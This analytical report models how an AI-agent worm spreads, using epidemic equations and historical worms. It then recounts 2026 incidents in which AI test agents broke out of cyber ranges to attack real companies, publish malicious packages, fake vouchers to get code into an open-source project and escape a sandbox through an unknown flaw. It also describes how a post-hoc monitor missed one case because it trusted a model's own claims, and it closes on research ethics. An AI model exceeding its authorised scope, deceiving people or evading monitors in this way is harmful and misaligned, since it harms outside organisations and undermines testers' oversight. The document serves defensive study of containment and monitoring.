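In the 15 seven-day runs in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the worm on average identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, controlled 23.1 of the 33 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. It reached half the network in about five days. Copies made further copies, up to seven generations from the first.

The paper overstates the share of hosts the worm controlled, giving 73.8% instead of 70.0%. This makes the worm look worse at copying itself than it was. Because 61.8% of hosts carried a copy, the gap between hosts controlled and hosts carrying a copy appears to be 12 points when it is about eight. Goldman (2026) repeated the error in Fortune, writing in *A new AI-powered computer worm* that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines.

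The paper's counts for individual hosts add up to 996 attempts, or about 66 per run. Together, all the copies in a run made nine or ten attempts a day. About a third succeeded, so the worm gained roughly three hosts a day.

### A model of spread and removal

Epidemiologists have a standard model for diseases that people can catch again after they recover. It also suits a worm on a network where a cleaned host can catch the worm again:

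dI/dt = βI(v − I/N) − δI

- N is the number of hosts on the network, I is the number currently infected, and dI/dt is how fast I changes, in hosts per day.
- v is the share of hosts that the worm can exploit, from 0 to 1.
- β (beta) is the number of hosts per day that one infected host would take over if every host it attacked were vulnerable and uninfected.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which defenders clean infected hosts. A host stays infected for 1/δ days on average.

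I/N is the share of hosts already infected, so v − I/N is the share that the worm can still infect. The first half of the equation counts new infections and the second half counts cleaned hosts.

At the start of an outbreak, I/N is close to zero and the equation becomes:

dI/dt ≈ (βv − δ)I

The number of infected hosts grows if the ratio βv/δ is above one and shrinks if it is below one. This ratio is called the reproduction number, which *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) defines as the expected number of new infections that one infected node causes.

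FakeCorp's results give a rough value for β. Every host was vulnerable and nobody cleaned any, so v = 1 and δ = 0. The model then produces a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises exponentially at first and flattens as the worm runs out of hosts. On this curve, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts is multiplied by e^β each day. It starts at 1 to 32 and reaches 1 to 1 when the worm holds half the network. If that takes five days:

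β = ln(32) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.7 per day

At this rate, the number of infected hosts would double about once a day in the early stages. If every host is vulnerable, defenders can stop the growth only by cleaning infected hosts within about 1.4 days (1/0.7) on average. If 5% of hosts are vulnerable, βv is one-twentieth as large and defenders have about 29 days.

Even if defenders miss the 1.4-day deadline, some hosts will be uninfected at any given time, because the infection levels off when hosts are infected as fast as they are cleaned, at I/N = v − δ/β. If defenders take five days to clean each host, the worm would persist on about 71% of a fully vulnerable network, but they would eliminate it if only 5% of hosts were vulnerable.

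An outbreak that starts from one host can also die out by chance, because defenders may clean that host before it infects another. If infections and cleaning happen at random at these rates, the chance that the outbreak dies out is δ/βv, so a worm with a reproduction number of two would fail about half the time.

### Linear growth

The calculation of β assumed logistic growth, but the researchers report that the worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. The table compares the logistic curve with a straight line. Both start at one host and reach half the network on day five.

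| Day | Hosts infected, logistic curve | Hosts infected, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 26.4 | 22.7 |

The straight line is closer than the logistic curve to the study's averages for day seven, which were 23.1 hosts controlled and 20.4 carrying a copy. On a network this small, the two forecasts differ by only a few hosts. On a network of 3,300 equally vulnerable hosts, the logistic curve would reach half the hosts in about 12 days, while the straight line, at 3.1 hosts a day, would take almost a year and a half. The FakeCorp results are too limited to show which forecast is more accurate.

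Growth is linear when extra copies of a worm don't add to the total rate of successful attacks. In FakeCorp, extra copies may have had to wait longer for answers from the language model, because all the copies in a run shared enough computing power for about ten requests at a time. The easiest hosts were also usually compromised first, so later copies faced harder targets. Averaging across runs may also have made the curve look straighter. If the worm starts spreading quickly on day one in some runs and on day three in others, the average rises more steadily than any single run.

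The worm also chose targets differently from the model. FakeCorp's agents reserved targets so that no two would attack the same host, and they could skip hosts that another copy had taken. The model assumes that infected hosts attack others at random and waste more and more time on hosts that are already infected.

β can also change during an attack. In the run with the leaked management passwords, the same worm on the same network spread much faster once it found them. A faster processor would raise β as well, since each target takes hundreds of requests to the model.

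### Which way each condition biases the result

Making every host vulnerable exaggerates both the speed and the reach of the worm. If 5% of a network's hosts are vulnerable, the worm can never infect more than 5%. The effect on speed depends on how long the agent spends on sound hosts, meaning those it cannot break into. The 29-day figure assumes that a sound host occupies the agent for as long as a vulnerable one, which is about 35 hours at the estimated β. With 5% vulnerable, the agent meets an average of 19 sound hosts for each vulnerable one:

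time per new infection = 35 hours + 19 × time spent on each sound host

An agent that gives up on a sound host after one hour would infect a new host every 54 hours, so defenders would have just over two days to clean each infected host instead of 29. If it gave up after ten hours, they would have about nine days. FakeCorp had no sound hosts, so the study could not measure how long an agent works on one before giving up.

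The value of v depends on the worm as well as the network. For a worm with one built-in attack, v is the share of hosts with the flaw it exploits, and it falls to zero once everyone installs the fix. For an AI worm, v is the share of hosts with any weakness the agent can exploit, so a single patch won't be enough. Fixing weaknesses generally still lowers v, and the worm stops growing once βv falls below δ. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, argues in Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* (2026) that defenders cannot stop such a worm by patching, but this is true only of a single patch.

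The flat network also exaggerates the spread, because every copy could attack every host. On the website for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers say that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach. They did not test this, but epidemic theory makes it plausible. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) calculates the reproduction number from a matrix of how many infections each part of a network causes in every other part.

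Suppose a company has two similar subnets, and each infected host infects an average of 0.8 hosts in its own subnet and 0.3 in the other. Neither subnet could sustain the worm alone, but the worm's reproduction number across both is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so it grows. If a stricter firewall cuts the cross-infections to 0.1, the number falls to 0.9 and the worm dies out.

FakeCorp had no domain controller, which may have slowed the worm. Capturing one could give a worm control of many machines at once.

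The lack of defences exaggerates the spread, because security software would have blocked some attacks, lowering the infection rate β, and defenders would have cleaned some hosts, raising the recovery rate δ. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's scanning and repeated break-in attempts. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, pointed out to Goldman that a worm running its own model has to move large model files around the network, and security teams could notice the traffic.

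The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A stealthier worm might survive longer on each host, but it could also move more slowly because it would scan less and wait between attempts. The net effect on spread is unclear.

The shared pool of processors may have sped up the early spread and slowed the later spread, so it could bias the result in either direction. The worm had the equivalent of several GPUs from the start, but capturing more gave it no extra capacity. If the five designated hosts had contained real GPUs of the types in the pool, they could have handled 15 to 30 requests at once, while the pool's capacity was fixed at about ten.

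GPUs were also unusually common in FakeCorp, where five of the 33 hosts (15%) were meant to have one powerful enough to run the model. The researchers estimate that NVIDIA, the main manufacturer, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. But these are concentrated in data centres, and many offices have none. A worm in such an office would depend on GPUs elsewhere, and defenders could block its connection to them.

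Two other conditions probably make the worm look weaker than it could be. Every run ended after seven days, and the worm might have compromised more hosts with more time. The language model also dated from 2025, and a better one might make fewer coding errors and need fewer attempts per host.

Most of the large biases exaggerate the danger to an ordinary company. Multiplying the result by a few correction factors cannot fix them, because the conditions interact. For example, a firewall that slows the worm also gives defenders more time to clean hosts.

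### The researchers' reply

The researchers say they built the worm to test feasibility. They wanted to isolate the agent's ability to reason about weaknesses and adapt its attacks, not to measure how it would fare on a mostly secure or actively monitored network.

This is a good defence of the experiment, because if the worm had failed on a hardened network, nobody could have told whether the agent was incapable of spreading or had found nothing to exploit. Agee, who called FakeCorp a "target-rich test environment", agrees that the study shows the approach is possible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

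The researchers' conclusion that the worm is a "self-sustaining process" regardless of the limitations goes further than the evidence. In the epidemic model, a worm sustains itself only if it infects new hosts faster than defenders clean the old ones, and nobody cleaned any hosts in FakeCorp. In the main runs, the researchers also supplied the computing power that a self-sustaining worm would have to capture. The separate GPU test supports the narrower claim that the worm can often set up its model on a captured machine.

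### Code Red and Slammer

Researchers have used the logistic model for real worms since 2001, when Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected host tried random internet addresses. In the first version, a bug made all the hosts generate the same sequences of addresses, so they mostly tried addresses that others had already tried, and the worm spread only linearly. A nearly identical version without the bug appeared on 19 July. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that this version infected more than 359,000 hosts in less than 14 hours.

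In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a logistic curve to that day's traffic. They assumed that the number of vulnerable hosts was fixed, that every infected host attacked at the same rate, and that nobody repaired infected hosts. The curve matched well with an early growth rate of 1.8 per hour, which corresponds to βv in the model above. Towards the end, the number of infected hosts departed from the curve, partly because owners were repairing their machines and partly because the worm was programmed to stop at midnight.

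Code Red became active again on 1 August with the same code, but its growth rate was only 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable hosts had fallen to less than 40% of the July figure. A forecast based on the July rate would have overestimated the August growth rate by a factor of about 2.6. *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (Staniford, 2001) reported the new rate that same day, but by then the worm had infected nearly all the hosts it could.

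Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread very quickly because it could infect a host with a single packet and did not wait for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes and at least 75,000 hosts in total. Staniford and colleagues had correctly warned the year before that a worm could infect most vulnerable hosts in minutes, but they had not predicted when such a worm would appear or how many hosts it would infect.

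For a worm that picks addresses at random, the early growth rate has a simple formula:

growth rate = addresses tried per second × vulnerable hosts ÷ all possible addresses

The Internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. Early in the outbreak, each copy of Slammer tried an average of about 4,000 of them a second. With 75,000 vulnerable hosts, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.07 per second, so the number of infected hosts would double every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, gives the observed doubling time as 8.5 seconds. The formula is therefore quite accurate, but both the scanning speed and the number of hosts came from measurements of the outbreak itself.

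The table shows how quickly defenders would have had to clean infected hosts to stop each worm's early growth, calculated as one divided by the growth rate.

| Worm | Early doubling time | Average cleaning time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 59 minutes | 86 minutes |
| AI worm in FakeCorp, if growth was logistic | 1 day | 1.4 days |

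Even measurements made afterwards can disagree. Moore and colleagues give Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, while the 1.8-per-hour rate implies 23.

The AI worm is by far the slowest in the table, which gives people time to respond. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every host it could.

The Slammer worm's spread stopped fitting the logistic curve after about three minutes because its copies were competing for network bandwidth. A forecast based only on its first minute would have missed the slowdown. Copies of an AI worm could similarly compete for GPUs, and a forecast based only on the first copies might miss that limit.

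### Mirai and WannaCry

Mirai, which spread through cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, shows why removal matters. It logged in with factory-set passwords and stayed only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removed it. Unless the owner also changed the password or blocked access, Mirai could soon infect the device again. Security researchers knew beforehand that factory passwords were common. To forecast the spread, they would also have needed to know how many of these devices were reachable from the Internet and how often people restarted them.

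In 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of machines within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. About two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited, but nobody knew how many organisations had failed to install it or how many vulnerable machines an infected one could reach. The outbreak slowed after a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running. The worm was written to stop if the address responded, a feature that no epidemic model would have included.

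FakeCorp includes a host with the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and the AI worm exploited that flaw in eight of 30 attempts. An AI worm can therefore be less reliable than conventional malware against a particular flaw and still spread further, because it can also attack hosts without that flaw.

A worm that chooses its targets is harder to model than one that picks them at random. Code Red II, an August 2001 worm unrelated to the original Code Red, tried addresses close to its own seven times out of eight. Staniford and colleagues found it much harder to model because its spread depended on where vulnerable hosts were clustered. An AI agent can choose targets using passwords and network information it finds along the way, so its path depends even more on the particular network.

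### Measurements that would allow a forecast

A forecast of how far an attack would spread depends on more than the success rate measured in a laboratory. *AgentWorm* (2026) studies attacks that spread through messages between AI agents. Against the most resistant model it tested, 40% of attacks succeeded. The paper projected that about 95% of agents would end up infected, assuming that each agent had five active connections and that monitoring removed 5% of infected agents per cycle. Under the same formula, the attack would die out if monitoring removed 70% per cycle.

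For an AI worm on company networks, a useful forecast would need at least these measurements:

- The share of hosts that the agent can exploit. Testers could estimate it by running the agent, with permission and under supervision, against random samples of hosts at many companies. A count of missing software updates would be too low because it leaves out weak passwords and faulty settings.
- Which hosts can reach which others, including through shared passwords and administrator accounts. Firewall rules alone do not show this, because a stolen password may let an intruder through a permitted connection.
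- How long the agent spends on vulnerable and sound hosts. A cyber range can measure this well if its builders vary the share of sound hosts, for example from none to 95%.
- How long defenders take to notice and clean an infected host, and how often the worm returns. Companies could take these times from incident records and exercises.
- How many hosts have a suitable GPU, how soon the worm reaches one, and how many copies each GPU can support.

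These quantities vary between companies, so the prediction should be a range of outcomes rather than a single curve. An average could be misleading. If half of the companies have a reproduction number of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average is one, but the worm would die out in the first group and could spread widely in the second.

A forecast for the whole Internet would also need the rate at which the worm spreads from one company to another. The FakeCorp runs cannot measure this rate because each began with a compromised machine inside the network. A worm that spread quickly within companies could still remain rare if it seldom reached new ones.

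Researchers could test the forecasting method in a range before relying on it. They could measure the agent's speed on one network, then publish a prediction for a larger network with firewalls, secure hosts and active defenders before releasing the worm there. If the prediction failed, they would know that the model was missing something important. Adjusting the model to fit the curve after each run would not test whether it can predict an attack's spread.

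## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of several real organisations and tried to trick real people into running harmful code. The agents were trying to finish exercises that their testers had set. They could reach outsiders because the testing company Irregular had left internet access open by mistake in its tests, AISI had opened it on purpose in its own, and OpenAI's restriction on it had failed.

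### Irregular's open connection

AI developers use Irregular's simulated environments to test models before release. Some of these environments had an internet connection that neither Irregular nor its customer Anthropic knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models used this connection to break into three organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed.

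In four of the six runs, the agent's target was a fictional company whose name happened to match a real domain. The agent had trouble reaching the simulated company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that its invented names are not in use, but its staff missed this little-known domain.

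In another run, an agent published harmful software on a public registry. Fifteen outside machines installed it within about an hour, and the agent used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an agent that could not reach its simulated target scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found all three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

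In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a batch that this search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and that Irregular told the company about this on 29 July.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. That explains the attacks on the company whose name matched the one in the scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three had the open connection in common, so choosing a better name would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

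### AISI's deliberate access

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

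The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so some of the activity may have gone on for three days. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th and stopped the tests within about an hour. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the runs themselves.

Open Internet access also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left messages and account details online, and agents in other runs found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was responsible for two of the 19 actions, used an access key that another company's model had left publicly accessible. Resetting the range between runs cannot make the runs independent if agents can store their progress on the Internet.

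### OpenAI's restricted environment

In July, OpenAI models under test escaped a restricted environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which ran over a weekend, but could not tell which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI identified its own models as the source (OpenAI, 2026).

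Another OpenAI case did not involve a cyber range. In June, during an internal test, an agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government statistics portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It saw aggregate statistics and file names, but no personal records. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Isolating only hacking exercises would not prevent a case like this.

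### Faults in the instructions and tasks

Irregular's environments were mistakenly left connected to the internet, and the prompts wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. When Claude reached real systems, it therefore had a reason to treat them as part of the exercise. Realistic ranges make this confusion worse because builders fill them with convincing companies and websites. An agent that finds a real company then has little reason to conclude that it has left the range.

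None of Anthropic's prompts listed which systems the agent was allowed to attack. AISI's prompt named the range's networks as permitted targets and several other systems as off limits, but it did not explain what the agents could do on the Internet. A rule that named the permitted networks and prohibited attacks on everything else would have made the limits clear in both cases, though it would not have enforced them.

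Many of the agents also faced tasks they could not complete, or thought they could not. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when an agent had trouble reaching its simulated target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that every solution lay outside the permitted scope. In the January incident, Claude broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to. Testers should therefore check that a task is solvable and give the agent a way to stop.

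Some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks do not explain every incident. Still, the incidents that involved impossible tasks suggest that ranges without a planted route, such as Zero Energy, need especially strict isolation, because an agent that cannot find a solution there may look outside the range.

### Why a pilot would probably miss the problem

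Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is exactly one in 10,000, and a company tries out a new range with 300 runs before relying on it. The chance that none of those runs goes wrong is:

(1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

The pilot would therefore show no failures 97% of the time. The company would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. AISI estimates that a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 30,000 runs would cost about $2.5 million.

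The failures would still occur once the range was in regular use. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model is released, often within two or three days. With 5,000 simulations per release, there would be an average of five failures over ten releases.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every run is equally risky. Four of the six runs that Anthropic first identified used the same scenario. The incidents also tended to happen after hundreds of turns, so a pilot of short runs would be even less informative. AISI's test was much riskier, with problems in 8% of runs. If those runs had been independent, a pilot of 30 would have had about a 92% chance of revealing at least one problem, provided that someone examined the results.

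Testing the boundary directly is a much easier way to find faults than waiting for an agent to misuse it. The open connection in Irregular's environments was probably available in every run of the affected tests, but agents rarely used it to attack anyone. Checking every outbound path before the first run could have revealed the fault.

Rare events are also hard to find in the records afterwards. Irregular notes that ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent is supposed to do on a range, because its task is to attack. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Reviewing these at one minute each would take a person about 77 working years, so Anthropic had Claude do it. The search found the four known incidents and no others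 as serious.

Live monitoring is simpler on a range that is meant to be offline, because any connection to an outside address should raise an alarm. AISI could not have used this rule in July because its agents were allowed to download tools. A monitor would have had to tell those downloads apart from attacks.

### Operational error or model behaviour

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the set-up, judging them in July to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The testers had asked Claude to attack a company and told it that it could not reach the Internet, but they had left the connection open. The newest of the three models also stopped by itself after identifying its target as real.

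Irregular argued that the attacks on the company with the matching name show nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about the models' abilities but not about their behaviour, since a model that is able to break into a website might not do so.

After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had put too much trust in what the models said they believed. It now attributes their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on, and partly to recklessness. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

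The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software. Anthropic showed each result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the history that led up to it. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue. Adding stronger evidence that the Internet was real, shortly before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine it was contacting was on the public Internet.

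In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often Mythos 5 stopped after the reminder.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These results give each side some support. A clear instruction made a large difference, as one would expect if poor prompts were to blame. But the effect faded within three turns, and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A rule stated once at the start may therefore have little influence by the time the agent has a reason to break it.

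Comparisons between models in the same environment are further evidence that behaviour matters. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

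Neither comparison is conclusive. AISI's runs influenced one another, and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. The model that stopped by itself in July may have done so by chance, since it continued its attack in most of Anthropic's replays.

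Newer models will not necessarily behave better either. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Some commentators suspected that the incidents were publicity stunts to show how powerful the new models were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This is unlikely in the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew whose model was responsible.

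The set-up and the models' behaviour both contributed to the incidents. Bad behaviour explains why some agents attacked outsiders when others with the same access did not, but the attacks could do harm only because the set-up let agents reach real systems. Range builders control only the set-up, so they need to assume that an agent will misbehave. AISI has adopted this principle, which matches the Australian advice not to rely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

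### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had completed a first phase of improvements with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. It had promised to:

- treat internet access as something staff must justify for each test, and control it more finely;
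- monitor runs as they happen, with the ability to flag or block actions that are out of scope;
- redesign tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its instructions, and check that each task has the intended solution.

AISI kept Internet access off when it tested models on Zero Energy in November. The range's router fault did not open a path out, but it shows that a network can contain an unintended connection even after its builders have tightened their checks.

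Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by the end of August, according to Reuters. It now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they can run such models without cyber safeguards. It also checked its new monitors against the earlier incidents. The monitors that block actions during a run caught the incidents reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation as true. A record of where the traffic went would not have depended on those claims.

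On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how outside organisations test its models. The review covers how to identify high-risk tests, agree on their scope and decide whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. It also covers passwords, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and who must be notified if something goes wrong. OpenAI introduced stricter controls in its own research environment after the Hugging Face intrusion and accepted that they would slow its work.

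Irregular disabled the scenario with the matching company name and reviewed its logs. It intends to check fictional names repeatedly, since someone may register a matching domain after a range is built. It has also promised, without giving a date, to publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely. OpenAI plans to take part in that work.

METR is involved in reviews of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI also intends to work with METR. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks and includes access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This review should test Anthropic's conclusions better than the company's own research can, because Anthropic chose which experiments to run and used language models to grade many of the results.

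Three US agencies also responded, publishing ten voluntary practices on 16 October for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies advise testers to expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up, and to send all permitted internet traffic through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also recommend placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, to detect unauthorised access. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they advise testers to confirm that the monitoring, logs and emergency shutdown all work before restarting a test.

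The US practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An agent's attack on an outside company can therefore be a control incident even if the testers forgot to put the company off limits.

The agencies also ask organisations to report near misses. These reports are especially valuable when serious failures are rare, because ten companies that each see one near miss may not realise they share a problem. The British government plans to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses in a forthcoming law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

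### What stricter isolation costs in realism

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. How much realism a range loses without that access depends on what the agent would have used it for.

If an agent needs only common tools, builders can store copies inside the range, as FakeCorp's did, and lose very little. Documentation is harder to replace because nobody can predict every page an agent will look up. Attacks that involve public websites or strangers are the hardest to reproduce, since the builders have to imitate both the services and the people. AISI's September tests of GPT-6 Astra show that researchers can study at least some of this behaviour in simulations, although a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

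Working without internet access seems to be only a modest handicap for models trying to take over a company network. Two models solved Zero Energy offline in every run they completed. A failure offline is harder to interpret, so testers could start every model offline and consider limited access only for those that fail. Many of the most capable models would then never need a connection.

Some precautions barely reduce realism. Builders can register a domain for each fictional company, so an agent that looks for the company online finds a website the testers own. They can also tell the agent which block of network addresses is in scope without revealing which hosts are there.

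None of these steps would reliably stop a model that can find unknown flaws in the software around it, as OpenAI's models did. An air gap would offer much stronger protection, but the developer of a closed model would then have to trust an outside tester with a copy of the model, one of the developer's most valuable secrets.

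## The ethics of building and publishing self-propagating code

When test agents attacked outside systems in 2026, the testers could usually end the attack by stopping the run. A worm that escapes can keep spreading after its makers switch off the first copy, because every host it captures can attack others. Each copy also repeats any mistakes in the code. The owners of the computers it reaches never agreed to take part in the experiment and may not know it exists. Researchers therefore have to justify building a worm and decide how much to publish about it.

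### Two early worms

The first programs called worms did useful work, such as drawing animations with the spare computing power of idle machines. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe running them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers on one network. They knew that the worms depended on their colleagues' trust, and they left out any code for writing to disks so that a worm could not damage files left on an idle machine. A worm could run on a computer only if the computer had signalled that it was free and then accepted the program.

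One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and by morning dozens had crashed. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted and crashed every machine that loaded it. The worm was still short of machines, so it kept searching for more. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, but the researchers had prepared a message that would stop every worm on the network. The message worked, but by then 100 machines around the building had crashed. The researchers later wrote a program that watched for worms growing too large and could shut them down.

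Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm onto the Internet in November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's 1991 ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris*, he wanted to show that network security was inadequate. He meant the worm to spread widely without slowing anyone's computer, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. But he feared that defenders would program their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh "yes".

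Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. If a computer answered 70 times a day that it was already infected, and the worm copied itself anyway one time in seven, the computer would gain ten extra copies a day. Shutting a machine down removed the worm, but people typically did that only every week or two. After a week, the computer would have 70 extra copies, all checking other machines and producing more copies there.

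The worm crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Both worms got out of control because of mistakes their makers had not foreseen. The Xerox researchers could recover because they had prepared a way to stop their worm and were using their employer's machines. Morris used other people's machines and deliberately made his worm hard to detect and stop, and a rule he included to defeat defenders caused most of the damage.

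### The Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, sets out ethical principles for computing research. It takes three from the Belmont Report, the 1979 US guide to research on human subjects, and adds a fourth.

US rules define a human subject as a living person whom researchers interact with or hold identifiable private information about. An experiment on 33 virtual machines has no human subjects, so a university ethics board might decide there is nothing to review. *The Menlo Report* argues that the better test is whether the research could harm people.

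The first principle, respect for persons, requires voluntary participation and consideration for people who are not subjects of the research but are affected by it. Researchers cannot get consent from everyone a worm might reach, as they would from patients in a medical trial, so they have to isolate the worm to make sure it reaches none of them.

Beneficence means increasing the likely benefits, reducing the likely harms and assessing both systematically. For a worm, that means leaving out any ability the research question doesn't need, and ending the experiment once that question is answered. The 15 runs on FakeCorp, each a week long, gave a more reliable average than five would have, but each run was another chance for something to go wrong.

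Justice requires that benefits and burdens be shared fairly. The researchers gain a publication, and companies with large security teams can act on the warning. An escaped worm would do the most harm to organisations with old, poorly maintained systems, and these organisations are the least able to respond. Releasing free detection tools would spread the benefits more fairly.

Under the added principle, respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for their actions. Openness can conflict with beneficence. *The Menlo Report* warns that published details can give criminals a blueprint, and lists malicious actors among the groups researchers must consider.

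*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* names the research team, the public and other researchers as affected groups. It acknowledges that criminals could use its methods, but the only public interest it describes is in the worm staying isolated. The public also has a stake in what the team publishes, because a criminal who learned from the paper could do more damage than the prototype did.

The Menlo principles are voluntary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected to this and urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow binding privacy laws instead of adopting principles that nobody could enforce (EPIC, 2012). Researchers also have reasons to be lenient with themselves. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) point out in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* that the pressure to publish, win tenure and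 deliver on grants can conflict with ethics.

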